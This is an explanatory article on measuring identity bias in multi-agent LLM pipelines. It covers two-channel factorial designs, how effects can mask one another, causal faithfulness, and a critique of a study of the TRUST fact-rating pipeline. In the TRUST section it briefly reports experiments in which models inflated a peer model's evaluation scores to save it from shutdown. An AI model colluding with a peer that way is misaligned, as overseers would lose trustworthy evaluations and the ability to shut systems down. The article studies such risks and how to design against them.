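# Testing an LLM pipeline for identity bias when the effects of different channels can hide one another

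## Identity channels and the effects a test can measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM pipeline connects several LLMs, so that one drafts an answer, another checks its facts, and another scores it, while ordinary code carries the text from step to step. Most of what passes through the pipeline is the work itself, but some of it identifies whose work it is or who asked for it.

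Identity bias is a change in a model's output caused by information about who the source or the user is, with the content held fixed. If a judge model gives an essay 82 points with the author's name and 78 without it, the name has added four points. An experimenter can test for this bias by hiding the name, running the pipeline again and comparing the outputs. However, identity information tends to reach the models in a pipeline through several channels at once. Hiding one channel may leave others in place, and the effect of one may depend on whether another is present. The test result therefore depends on which channels the experimenter hides, and in which combinations.

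### Where identity enters a pipeline

A channel is a route by which identity information reaches a model in the pipeline. A route that carries a name only to code that takes the median of three scores is not a channel, because the name doesn't affect the result.

The most obvious channel is metadata. Code that passes text between models often attaches the name of the model that wrote it. TRUST, a pipeline that scores political statements, does this, and *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tests it for identity bias.

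A label can convey identity without a name. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the prompt usually marks each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. For cases where a model and its peer disagreed, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, subtracted the rate at which the model kept its own answer from the rate at which it switched to the peer's. For Qwen-32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 when they removed the labels but left the answers unchanged. The debaters in that setup were copies of one model, so an unbiased debate should produce a gap near zero on average. Every test of this kind uses the same basic step of removing the identity marker while keeping the content.

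Other channels carry the user's identity. Chat assistants may store facts about a person and insert them before the question, and those facts can appear where they have no obvious relevance. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) put demographic cues into requests for computer code. References to the user's nationality appeared in 30.2% of the models' written reasoning but only 8.6% of the final answers, while greeting references rose from 19.2% of the reasoning to 65.4% of the answers. These references show that the cue reached the model's text, but not that the code got worse.

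User identity can also be conveyed through a first name, a dialect or the record of an earlier conversation, and researchers have often treated these as interchangeable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice, on questions where the right answer does not depend on race or gender. They signalled race in four ways: a stored first name, a stored description such as "Black male", an earlier conversation, and a rewrite of the question in African American Vernacular English. For each prompt they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one given with no cue, and then correlated these shifts across prompts. Names and explicit descriptions of the same group shifted the answers in fairly similar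 ways (a correlation of about 0.84). The shifts from dialect correlated much less with those from the other cues (about 0.49). The direction of a group difference could also depend on the cue. On legal questions to GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

Part of that disagreement comes from the cues themselves. A dialect signals who is asking, but it also changes the wording of the question, so it is much harder to hold the content fixed when varying dialect than when varying a name in a metadata field.

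The position of an identity cue also matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) placed names and explicit descriptions either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message, and compared both with conversation histories. The most explicit cues produced the largest differences between groups. Real conversations seldom contain such cues, so a tester who relies on them may be measuring a channel that rarely operates in practice.

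Writing style is the hardest channel to close because it is part of the content. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, removed model names from short political analyses and trained T5, a small language model, to sort the texts by the family of model that had written them. On statements absent from the training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.978, where 1 means no errors. Some of the stylistic clues were simple, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". The classifier's score shows that the text carries the signal, but not that the models in a pipeline can detect it without such training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no examples, named the right one of four families about 70% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on a small sample. So a cell in which the experimenter considers identity hidden may still reveal it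 to one model and not to another.

### Two channels, four cells

Two channels are enough to show everything that can go wrong with a test, and they keep the arithmetic short. Call them A and B. In the language of experimental design each is a factor, its settings (visible and hidden) are its levels, and one combination of settings is a cell. Write y for the average outcome in a cell, with A's setting as the first digit and B's as the second, 1 for visible and 0 for hidden:

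- y11: both channels visible, as in the production system
- y10: only A visible
- y01: only B visible
- y00: both hidden

As an invented example, take a pipeline in which one model drafts answers and a judge model scores them from 0 to 100. Channel A is the drafting model's name, attached to the draft. Channel B is a profile of the user, attached to the question. The experimenter gives the judge the same questions and the same drafts in all four cells and gets these average scores:

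| | B visible | B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **A visible** | y11 = 69 | y10 = 70 |
| **A hidden** | y01 = 65 | y00 = 60 |

A simple effect is the effect of one channel while the other stays at a stated setting. All effects here are visible minus hidden, so a positive number means that showing the identity raised the score. There are four of them:

- A with B visible: y11 − y01 = 69 − 65 = 4
- A with B hidden: y10 − y00 = 70 − 60 = 10
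- B with A visible: y11 − y10 = 69 − 70 = −1
- B with A hidden: y01 − y00 = 65 − 60 = 5

Texts on regression tend to call the same quantities conditional effects, as *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* points out.

A main effect is the effect of one channel averaged over both settings of the other:

- main effect of A = ½ [(y11 − y01) + (y10 − y00)] = ½ (4 + 10) = 7
- main effect of B = ½ [(y11 − y10) + (y01 − y00)] = ½ (−1 + 5) = 2

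The interaction is the amount by which one channel's effect changes when the other channel goes from hidden to visible:

I = (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00 = 69 − 70 − 65 + 60 = −6

Showing the profile takes six points off the effect of the model's name, and showing the model's name takes six points off the effect of the profile (from 5 to −1). This interaction is a property of the pair of channels. When it is zero, each channel has the same effect whether or not the other is shown, so simple and main effects are equal. When it is large, a main effect can differ from the effect in every actual setting. In the example, the main effect of the model's name is 7 points, but its effect is 10 points when the profile is hidden and 4 when it is shown. *Factorial experiments*, a set of course notes on design, advises readers not to interpret the main effects of factors that interact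 strongly.

### From the main effect to the effect in production

The production system has B visible, so anyone who wants to know what A does there needs the simple effect of A with B visible. It follows from the main effect and the interaction in a few steps. Write a1 for A's effect with B visible and a0 for A's effect with B hidden. By definition,

main effect of A = ½ (a1 + a0), and I = a1 − a0.

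The definition of I gives a0 = a1 − I. Putting that into the main effect gives ½ (2 a1 − I), which is a1 − I/2. Therefore

effect of A with B visible = main effect of A + I/2

and, in the same way, the effect of A with B hidden is the main effect minus I/2. With the numbers above, 7 − 3 = 4 and 7 + 3 = 10. The identity holds for B too: 2 − 3 = −1.

This is a case of a more general rule. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, treat a main effect as an average of the two simple effects, weighted equally by convention. Moving weight towards the "B visible" effect changes the average by the weight moved times I. Going from equal weights to full weight on "B visible" moves one half, so the average changes by I/2.

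How to weight the simple effects is a practical choice. If only a third of users had filled in a profile, the model's name would appear with a visible profile in a third of requests. Its average effect across all traffic would then be ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 10 = 8 points, which differs from the main effect and both simple effects. An experimenter should decide which of these effects the test should measure before running it.

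### A warning about halved interactions

Many textbooks define the interaction as half of I. *Factorial experiments* does so, and its reason is a tidy one: with the factor ½, the estimate of the interaction has the same variance as the estimate of a main effect. The unhalved I has four times that variance, and so twice the standard error. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, arrive at the same convention by dividing every effect in a two-factor experiment by two. (Readers who follow their worked example should know that it misprints the signs for the interaction. Their own rule, which multiplies the signs of the two main effects cell by cell, gives plus, minus, minus, plus, as in the formula for I.)

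The open textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* describes a weight-loss programme in which one part has an effect of 0.35 when another part is absent and 0.70 when it is present. The main effect is the average of the two, 0.525. The chapter reports an interaction of 0.175, which is half the value of I as defined here, 0.35. Adding half of I to the main effect gives 0.70, the effect when the other part is present. A reader who took 0.175 for I and halved it again would get about 0.61 and could easily miss the mistake.

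The interaction a regression reports also depends on how the factors are coded. Zhao and Ding show that coding hidden as 0 and visible as 1 gives I as the coefficient on the product of the two factors, while coding them as −1 and +1, with the usual doubling of the coefficients, gives I/2. The judge's scores would therefore yield an interaction of −6 under the first coding and −3 under the second. Under the 0/1 coding, the coefficient on A is the simple effect of A with B hidden (10 in the example), but analysts often misreport it as A's main effect. Readers need to know which definition and coding produced a published interaction to interpret it.

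### Which cells each test compares

A one-channel test, which engineers also call a single ablation, hides identity in one channel and leaves the others as they are in production. Statisticians call a series of such tests a one-factor-at-a-time design. An all-hidden test compares the production pipeline with a version that hides identity in every channel. Full crossing, which statisticians call a full factorial design, runs every combination of visible and hidden channels.

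| Test | Cells compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One-channel test of A | y11 and y01 | Effect of A with B visible |
| One-channel test of B | y11 and y10 | Effect of B with A visible |
| All-hidden test | y11 and y00 | Joint effect of both channels |
| Full crossing | all four | Every simple effect, both main effects and I |

An experimenter who runs both one-channel tests has three of the four cells but cannot compute the interaction without the fourth, y00. In the example, those tests would give 4 and −1. Adding them suggests that identity has a total effect of 3 points, but the all-hidden test gives 69 − 60 = 9. That 9 is the sum of the two main effects (7 + 2), which the all-hidden test alone cannot separate.

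One-channel tests are still the common choice. Ablation, which means switching off one part of a system and measuring what changes, probably became the usual way to test a pipeline because each further part adds only one cell and the result can be read directly as that part's contribution to the running system. A fully crossed design doubles in size with every channel, so six channels need 64 cells, compared with seven for the production system and six single ablations. Weeber and colleagues likewise gave each of their user profiles a single attribute (a gender, a race or an age) because testing all the combinations would have been "computationally infeasible".

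## Four ways in which real effects can look like none

Masking occurs when a test result is near zero even though identity changes outputs in some cell or for some cases. One-channel tests need few cells, but they can give zero in a pipeline where identity matters. An all-hidden test can also do this, though often in a different pipeline.

Four invented pipelines show how real effects can look like none. In each, a judge model approves or rejects drafts, and the outcome is the share it approves. A and B are two identity channels. The figures contain no noise, so every zero is exact.

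| | y00 | y10 | y01 | y11 | One-channel test of A | One-channel test of B | All-hidden test | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite additive effects | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant channels | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reversal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Opposite effects in different items | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

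### Opposite additive effects

Suppose the drafting model's name (A) raises the judge's approval rate by 0.10 and the user's profile (B) lowers it by 0.10, and neither effect depends on whether the other channel is visible. The approval rate is 0.30 both in production and with all identity information hidden, so the all-hidden test measures a difference of zero. The one-channel tests measure both effects in full. Hiding only the name lowers the rate to 0.20, which gives 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 for the name, and hiding only the profile raises it to 0.40, which gives 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 for the profile.

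A total effect of zero is still a concern because it holds only while both channels stay in place. If a product team drops the profile from the prompt for privacy reasons, the pipeline moves from y11 to y10 and the approval rate rises to 0.40, because nothing offsets the effect of the name. Requests from users who never filled in a profile are already in the y10 cell.

### Redundant channels

Now suppose both channels carry the same name, one in a metadata field and the other in a signature line at the foot of the draft. Either one alone raises the approval rate from 0.30 to 0.40, and adding the other has no further effect. Hiding one leaves the other in place, so each one-channel test compares 0.40 with 0.40. The all-hidden test removes both and shows the full +0.10.

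The formula from the previous section also gives zero. Each channel has a main effect of ½ (0 + 0.10) = 0.05, and adding half the interaction, ½ (−0.10) = −0.05, cancels it.

Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. An investigator who took away one throw at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The encyclopedia writes the window's state as the maximum of the two throws, and the approval rate here has the same form: 0.30 + 0.10 × max(A, B), where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. Both one-channel tests would give zero whether the coefficient were 0.02, 0.10 or 0.50.

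The same entry describes a variant, preemption, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. A pipeline has this structure if its code fills an empty name field from a log. Hiding the name in one place then makes it appear in another, and an experimenter who checks only the first place will believe the judge no longer receives it.

### Reversal

The third pipeline approves 0.30 of drafts when exactly one channel is visible and 0.40 when both or neither are. A judge could produce this pattern by treating incomplete provenance as a warning sign, for example when a draft has a name in its metadata but its signature has been removed.

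The all-hidden test gives zero, even though each one-channel test gives +0.10 and their sum would suggest that identity accounts for 0.20 of the approval rate. Both main effects are also zero, since A's effect is +0.10 with B visible and −0.10 with B hidden. An experimenter could therefore run all four cells and still miss the pattern by reporting only main effects, because it appears only in the interaction, which is +0.20, and in the simple effects.

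The right response to such a result is less obvious than in the other cases. Hiding one channel would lower the approval rate by ten percentage points, and hiding both would not change it on average. If production always shows both names, the penalty for a missing name is an artifact of the test, but if production sometimes loses one of them, the penalty already affects real drafts.

The two one-channel tests and the all-hidden test together detect all three of these patterns. Each test compares y11 with a different cell, so if all three differences are zero, the four cell averages are equal and no further analysis of them could find a difference. This holds only for two channels. With three, the same kinds of test leave some cells out of the comparison.

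### Opposite effects in different items

Equal cell averages can still hide an effect. Suppose half the drafts answer technical questions, half answer personal ones, and channel B has no effect. If the drafting model's name helps the technical drafts as much as it hurts the personal ones, the two effects cancel in the averages.

| | A visible | A hidden | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
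| Personal questions | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| All questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Every combination of A and B now averages 0.35, so crossing the channels more thoroughly would not reveal the effect. The experimenter also has to make question type a factor. The effect of A is then +0.10 for one type of question and −0.10 for the other, an interaction of 0.20 between channel and question type. The numbers would be the same if two families of judge model reacted in opposite ways to the same name, and the experimenter would then have to make model family a factor.

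Whether the average effect is zero depends on the mix of questions. If a share p of the questions is technical, the average effect is 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p), or 0.20p − 0.10. That is zero at p = 0.5 and +0.06 at p = 0.8. Careful designers often include equal numbers of each kind of item in a test set, which in this example makes the average zero. The same pipeline could pass on that test set and show a six-point effect on real traffic that is 80% technical.

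Ellery Eells, a philosopher of causation, used the term "mixed cause" for a factor that raises the probability of an outcome in some background conditions and lowers it in others. He objected to averaging over the conditions because the result depends on how common each one is, which is the dependence on p above. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, quotes his verdict that the "average effect is a sorry excuse for a causal concept". John Dupré had argued that a cause need only make a difference across a fair sample. Christopher Hitchcock later suggested that Eells and Dupré were describing different concepts, and that randomised experiments measure Dupré's.

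Both concepts are useful in a bias test. The average measures how much the approval rate would change across a given body of traffic if the name were removed. But a claim that a pipeline has no identity bias usually means that the name changes nobody's outcome, and the average does not show that.

Adding a factor works only if someone has thought of it. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the effects cancel across the levels of a variable nobody has measured. An experimenter can still look for signs of this by running each item several times with the name visible and several times with it hidden. If the name has no effect on any item, the difference between the two settings should vary across items no more than run-to-run noise would produce. Extra variation suggests that the name's effect differs between items, even if nobody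 yet knows which attribute of the items matters.

### Why a constant channel cannot mask another

In the first pipeline the two channels had opposite effects, and yet both one-channel tests came out right. This is true of additive effects in general. Let s be 1 when A is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let t do the same for B. As before, a0 is the effect of A with B hidden; b0 is the effect of B with A hidden. Then

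y = y00 + a0·s + b0·t + I·s·t

This equation fits any four cell averages, because it has four free numbers. The one-channel test of A keeps t at 1 in both arms and changes only s:

y11 − y01 = (y00 + a0 + b0 + I) − (y00 + b0) = a0 + I

The effect of B, b0, is present in both arms, so it cancels in the subtraction whatever its size or sign. If the channels do not interact, the test gives the correct answer, a0. Only the interaction term can make a real effect of A look like zero, and it does so when I = −a0. This happened with the redundant names, where a0 was +0.10 and I was −0.10.

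The argument holds for any number of channels. If the outcome is the sum of a part that depends on A and a part that depends on everything else, the second part is the same in both arms and cancels out of the difference between them.

The equation describes averages, so it doesn't show how effects can cancel across cases. If each item i has its own effect a0ᵢ and its own interaction Iᵢ, the test measures the average of a0ᵢ + Iᵢ across items. That average can be zero even when hardly any item has a sum of zero, as with the technical and personal questions.

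Leaving noise aside, a one-channel result near zero can therefore mask a real effect only if there is an interaction or a mixture of cases with opposite signs. Dietrich attributes the near-zero one-channel results in TRUST to channels that "act in opposite directions and cancel each other out", but opposite effects alone can't produce such results unless one of those two conditions also holds.

Two effects can be additive on one scale and interact on another. Approval rates cannot exceed 1, so many analysts model them in log-odds, the logarithm of the approved share divided by the rejected share. Suppose the name always adds about 0.44 in log-odds, which raises the approval rate from 0.30 to 0.40 when there is no user profile. If a flattering profile has already raised the rate to 0.95, the same step raises it only to about 0.967. The channels are perfectly additive in log-odds, but a one-channel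 test on approval rates would show an effect of less than two percentage points with the profile, compared with ten without it. That is an interaction of about −0.08 in approval rates.

### Is exact cancellation a coincidence?

The invented figures were chosen to cancel. Whether real effects cancel is an old question in causal inference, where researchers often have to infer causes from non-experimental data. They draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Under the faithfulness assumption, two variables are statistically independent only when the arrangement of the arrows makes them so, not because the strengths of the arrows offset one another. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up this assumption in the slogan "no causation without correlation".

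Germund Hesslow published the best-known challenge to the assumption in 1976. His example was that contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, in which a blood clot forms in a vessel, but they also lower the risk of it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis.

In a linear model, let α be the pills' effect on the chance of pregnancy, β the effect of pregnancy on the risk of thrombosis, and γ the pills' direct effect on that risk. The total effect of the pills on the risk is αβ + γ, which is zero when αβ = −γ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pills prevent 30 pregnancies per 100 women, a pregnancy adds 10 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women, and the pills directly add 3. The total effect is −0.3 × 10 + 3 = 0 cases per 10,000 women. Women taking the pills would get thrombosis as often as other women, even though the pills caused some cases and prevented others.

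In reality, the two routes do not balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the route through pregnancy is stronger for many women, so on the whole the pills prevent thrombosis. The entry also explains that holding pregnancy fixed recovers the direct effect. The pills raise the risk both among women who become pregnant and among women who do not. Hitchcock compared the two routes to component forces in mechanics, and the overall result to the net force.

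Identity in the first invented pipeline works like the pill, and the two channels are its routes. An all-hidden test removes the cause and measures the net effect, while a one-channel test blocks one route. Comparing the pill to the example of technical and personal questions would be a mistake. Weinberger argues that philosophers mistook Hesslow's case for one about differences between groups of women, when the point is that one cause acts by two routes. Dividing the women into finer groups would not separate the routes if both operate in every group.

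This kind of cancellation can be impossible to detect in observational data. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) explains why, following a result of Zhang and Spirtes. If the routes cancel, pills and thrombosis are independent overall but dependent among women with the same pregnancy status. A graph in which pills and thrombosis both cause pregnancy implies the same pattern, so the data are consistent with both the true graph and this absurd one. An experimenter with access to the pipeline's code is better off because they can use it to block either route.

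Defenders of faithfulness argue that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the parameter values that produce it have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible values. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares it to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board and hitting one particular line. For two additive channels, the board is a plane with A's effect on one axis and B's on the other. The all-hidden test gives exactly zero only on the line where the two effects sum to zero. If the effects vary continuously and neither determines the other, the probability of landing on that line is zero.

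### Near-cancellation and finite samples

No experiment measures an effect exactly, so two effects that nearly cancel can also look like none. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel's effect is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.10 and +0.10, independently of the other, and that the channels do not interact. The sum of the two effects then has a 19% chance of being within 0.02 of zero. Many pairs in that range are harmless because both effects are small. But among pairs in which at least one channel moves the outcome by more than 0.05, about 13% still have a joint effect within 0.02 of zero. With 1,000 separate drafts in each arm, the standard error of a difference between two approval rates near 0.30 is also about 0.02.

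Causal researchers have responded by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. Under λ-strong faithfulness, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes, the correlation between any two connected variables must exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. This rules out near-cancellation as well as exact cancellation, but it is a much stronger claim about the world. More data narrows the range of near-cancellations that go undetected but does not eliminate it. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* notes that, at any finite sample size, the effects of two routes can sum to a value too close to zero to detect.

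The coincidence argument does not apply to redundant channels. Their one-channel tests give zero because the outcome depends on whether at least one name is visible, which does not require the channels' strengths to balance. Redundant channels also do not violate faithfulness, since A does affect the outcome when B is hidden, a setting the one-channel test does not cover. Even someone who fully accepts faithfulness therefore cannot treat such a zero as evidence that the judge ignores names. This seems the most worrying of the four patterns for LLM pipelines, where the same name can easily appear in several places.

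### Systems that cancel by design

The measure-zero argument also assumes that effects arise as if drawn at random from a continuous range. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* illustrates the problem with rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers but turn up constantly because people do not pick numbers at random from a line. Likewise, if some process pushes effects towards balance, they may cancel often even though the set of balanced effects has measure zero.

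People can make effects cancel. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover objected to faithfulness because policymakers sometimes want two effects to cancel. In an example of Daniel Steel's that Weinberger retells, a city improves its roads, knowing that people will drive faster and that more of them will die. It also hires extra police to enforce the speed limit, and has just enough money to bring deaths back to their old level. Better roads then appear to have no effect on deaths. A developer could do the same to a pipeline by adjusting an instruction in one prompt until the all-hidden test gives zero, while the original bias remains in another channel. The more a team relies on a single summary test, the more likely its tuning is to produce this kind of cancellation.

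Evolution can also make effects cancel. The paper that draws the comparison with rational numbers describes sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal salt balance steady over a wide range of conditions. External salinity has several causal effects on the cell, but over that range the internal balance is statistically independent of it. Slugs with badly matched pumps tended to die before they could reproduce, so well-matched pumps are common.

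Kennaway generalises this to control systems, which hold some quantity steady despite outside disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. He simulated a simple controller under a randomly varying disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance. The controlled quantity, the only link between them, had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the output, both too small to distinguish from zero in his simulations. Collecting more data or changing the parameters slightly would not have altered the pattern. Experiments can also have this problem. Kennaway observes that in some of these systems, the absence of a correlation between a value the experimenter imposes and the measured outcome is itself the clue that a causal connection exists.

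An LLM pipeline could contain a controller that nobody recognizes as one. Suppose the judge model scores each draft, and code sets the pass mark in each cell so that 30% of drafts pass. Showing the drafting model's name might add ten points to every score. The pass mark would then rise by ten points in the cells with the name, and the approval rate would stay at 0.30 in all four cells. Anyone who recorded only approvals would find no effect of identity.

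Weinberger replies that the tuned examples leave out a variable. Once the model includes whatever coordinates the two effects, such as the city's policy on road deaths, faithfulness holds again as long as the effects do not cancel for at least one value of that variable. An experimenter can test for this kind of cancellation by fixing the pass mark at its value in the all-hidden cell and running the other cells again. If the name adds ten points to the scores, more drafts will then pass wherever it is visible. For untuned cancellations Weinberger makes a weaker argument, that a model that needs no coincidence explains and predicts better, even if nobody can say how improbable the coincidence is. That is a sensible rule for choosing between causal models, but an experimenter who can run the missing cell has less need of it.

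## The TRUST study and what its arms can show

The claim that channels cancel each other comes from Dietrich's test of TRUST. Hiding model names in one channel changed almost nothing, while hiding them in both changed somewhat more. Dietrich concluded that the two channels had opposite effects. A simpler explanation could also fit the figures, which is that the first channel had little effect and the second had some. Choosing between these explanations requires a condition the study did not run, with names hidden only in the second channel.

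### The pipeline and the experiment

In TRUST, a fact-checking model searches the web for evidence on a political statement and passes a report to three other models, the advocates. The critical advocate looks for weaknesses, the charitable one interprets the statement in its strongest plausible form, and the balanced one takes no side. Each gives the statement a score from −2 to +2 on three dimensions from Aristotle's rhetoric, Logos (the quality of the factual argument), Ethos (respect for opponents and social groups) and Pathos (emotional appeal). If the scores vary by more than a set threshold, there is a second round in which each advocate reads the other two advocates' scores and reasoning and may revise its own scores. A supervisor, which in this experiment is ordinary code, then takes the median on each dimension and converts the medians into a grade from A to E.

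The pipeline passes model names along with the text at three points. Before the first round, all three advocates receive the fact-checker's report, which includes the name of the fact-checker's model (channel A). For the second round, each advocate receives material that includes the names of the other two advocates' models (channel B). The supervisor also receives the names, but it is ordinary code, so this route does not count as a channel here.

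It would be one if the supervisor were an LLM. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) examined that version of TRUST in response to experiments in which models inflated a peer model's evaluation scores to save it from shutdown. The paper proposed deleting model names from the supervisor's input, the fact-checker's report and the second-round prompt, while keeping role labels such as "critical advocate". The bias study tests the last two of those edits. In its hidden arms (an arm is a set of runs with the same settings), a neutral placeholder replaces the model's name.

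The study used four families of advocates, each with a critical, a balanced and a charitable role. In the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2) played all three roles. The Mixed family, which is the production configuration, used Gemini for the critical role, GPT for the balanced one and Claude for the charitable one. The fact-checker was Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout.

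Dietrich wrote thirty political statements: ten with a clear ideological slant, ten on disputed evidence, and ten on current US politics that touch on respect for minorities, opponents or institutions. Each arm ran every statement five times, for 150 runs. Each model family went through two tests, each with a visible and a hidden arm, so the study had 16 arms and 2,400 runs. Only runs that reach a second round yield a score, so Dietrich lowered the variance threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 to get more of them. In the first set of visible arms, the number of runs that reached a second round still ranged from 58 of 150 for GPT to 135 of 150 for Gemini.

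### A score for movement towards peers

The study measures how far advocates move towards one another in the second round. For each advocate and each dimension,

revision = score in round 2 − score in round 1

peer gap = average round-1 score of the other two advocates − own round-1 score

signal = revision × sign of the peer gap

The sign is +1 if the peers' average lies above the advocate's own score and −1 if it lies below. A positive signal therefore means the advocate moved towards its peers, and a negative signal means it moved away. Cases with a peer gap of zero drop out because there is no direction to move in. The raw score of an arm is the average of its signals.

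Dietrich works through one case from the Mixed family with all names visible. The statement was that a minimum wage of $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. In the first round, GPT-5.2, the balanced advocate, gave it 0 for Logos, while Gemini gave −1 and Claude gave 0. GPT then lowered its score to −1. The revision is −1 − 0 = −1 and the peer gap is −0.5 − 0 = −0.5, so the signal, the product of their signs, is (−1) × (−1) = +1. All three advocates gave +1 for Pathos in the first round, so that dimension yields no signal.

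The formula uses the direction of the peers' average but ignores its distance. In the example, GPT started half a point above that average and ended half a point below it, so it was no closer to its peers than before, but the signal is a full +1.

Two details of the example matter for replicating the study. GPT-5.2 wrote in both rounds that it had no fact-check, although this run belongs to a visible arm, where it should have received the fact-checker's report and name. If the report was missing, the name was too, and channel A was closed in a run that belongs to the cell with both channels visible. A model's remark about its own prompt is weak evidence, but a log of the prompts would show whether the report was included. The example's statement is also missing from the thirty in the paper's appendix, as is the gun control statement mentioned in the results section. Both are in the list that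 accompanies a later TRUST paper, so the appendix probably prints the wrong list.

Dietrich calls movement towards peers sycophancy, but advocates can also change their scores simply because the pipeline asks them again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, took the questions on which the copies disagreed, and asked each copy to reconsider under matched conditions. When the copies had no information about the other answers, 37% of the answers changed. Showing the peers' answers raised this to 47%, and adding their reasoning raised it to 51%. More than half of the answers that changed when a copy saw its peers' answers also changed when it saw nothing. The rate varies widely by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

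In TRUST, such instability can push the raw score up. Suppose an advocate would give a statement 0 on average but draws −1 in the first round, while its peers give 0. The spread triggers a second round, in which the advocate draws again and returns to 0 on average. Its signal then averages +1, even if it never read what the others wrote. The families in which one model plays all three parts seem especially prone to this, since their advocates have similar averages to return to. A raw score of 0.6 therefore doesn't measure peer influence, let alone identity bias. The difference between a visible and a hidden arm is a better measure, because effects common to both arms cancel out.

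### The original coefficient

Dietrich adapted the raw score from the Identity Bias Coefficient of Choi and colleagues and kept the name, but the two quantities differ. The original starts from the gap described in the opening section, which is Conformity minus Obstinacy. Conformity is the rate at which an agent that disagrees with its peer switches to the peer's answer, and Obstinacy is the rate at which it keeps its own. The two rates can add up to less than 1 because an agent may pick a third answer. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions in MMLU, Conformity was 0.800 and Obstinacy was 0.192 with the own-or-peer labels, a gap of 0.608. Without the labels, the rates were 0.512 and 0.488, a gap of 0.024.

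A gap alone does not prove bias, since the agent may have found the peer's answer more convincing on its merits. Choi and colleagues separate the two with a model of belief. The agent gives every possible answer a mass, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. When it sees an answer in the debate, it adds weight to that answer's mass: w_self if the answer is its own and w_peer if it is the peer's. Write a_self and a_peer for the masses of the two answers beforehand, and T for the total mass afterwards. Then

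Conformity = (a_peer + w_peer) / T

Obstinacy = (a_self + w_self) / T

gap = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T

The difference in a is the part due to belief, and the difference in w is the part due to identity. Without labels, the agent cannot tell which answer is its own, so it must give both the same weight, and the identity part is zero. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. If T is the same in both conditions, it equals (w_peer − w_self) / T.

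In an invented example, an agent starts with a mass of 3 on its own answer, 1 on its peer's and none on any other. With labels, it adds 4 to the peer's answer and 1 to its own. The total is 9, so Conformity is 5/9, Obstinacy is 4/9 and the gap is +1/9. Without labels, it adds 2.5 to each answer, so Conformity is 3.5/9, Obstinacy is 5.5/9 and the gap is −2/9. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, 1/9 − (−2/9) = 3/9, which matches (4 − 1)/9. The agent started with more mass on its own answer, but the labels alone made it more likely to switch than to stay.

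Choi and colleagues computed the coefficient for five models on four benchmarks. It was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, meaning the model tilted towards its peer. Both exceptions were for Mistral-7B, which scored −0.015 on the medical questions and −0.145 on school mathematics. The tilt made some debates worse. When the researchers removed the labels, Qwen-32B abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often on the medical questions, while useful corrections fell by only 15%.

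The edit that removed the labels also changed how the answers were ordered. The labelled prompt always puts the agent's own answer first, while the unlabelled one shuffles the two. The coefficient therefore combines the effects of the label and the position. A cleaner test would shuffle the answers in both conditions.

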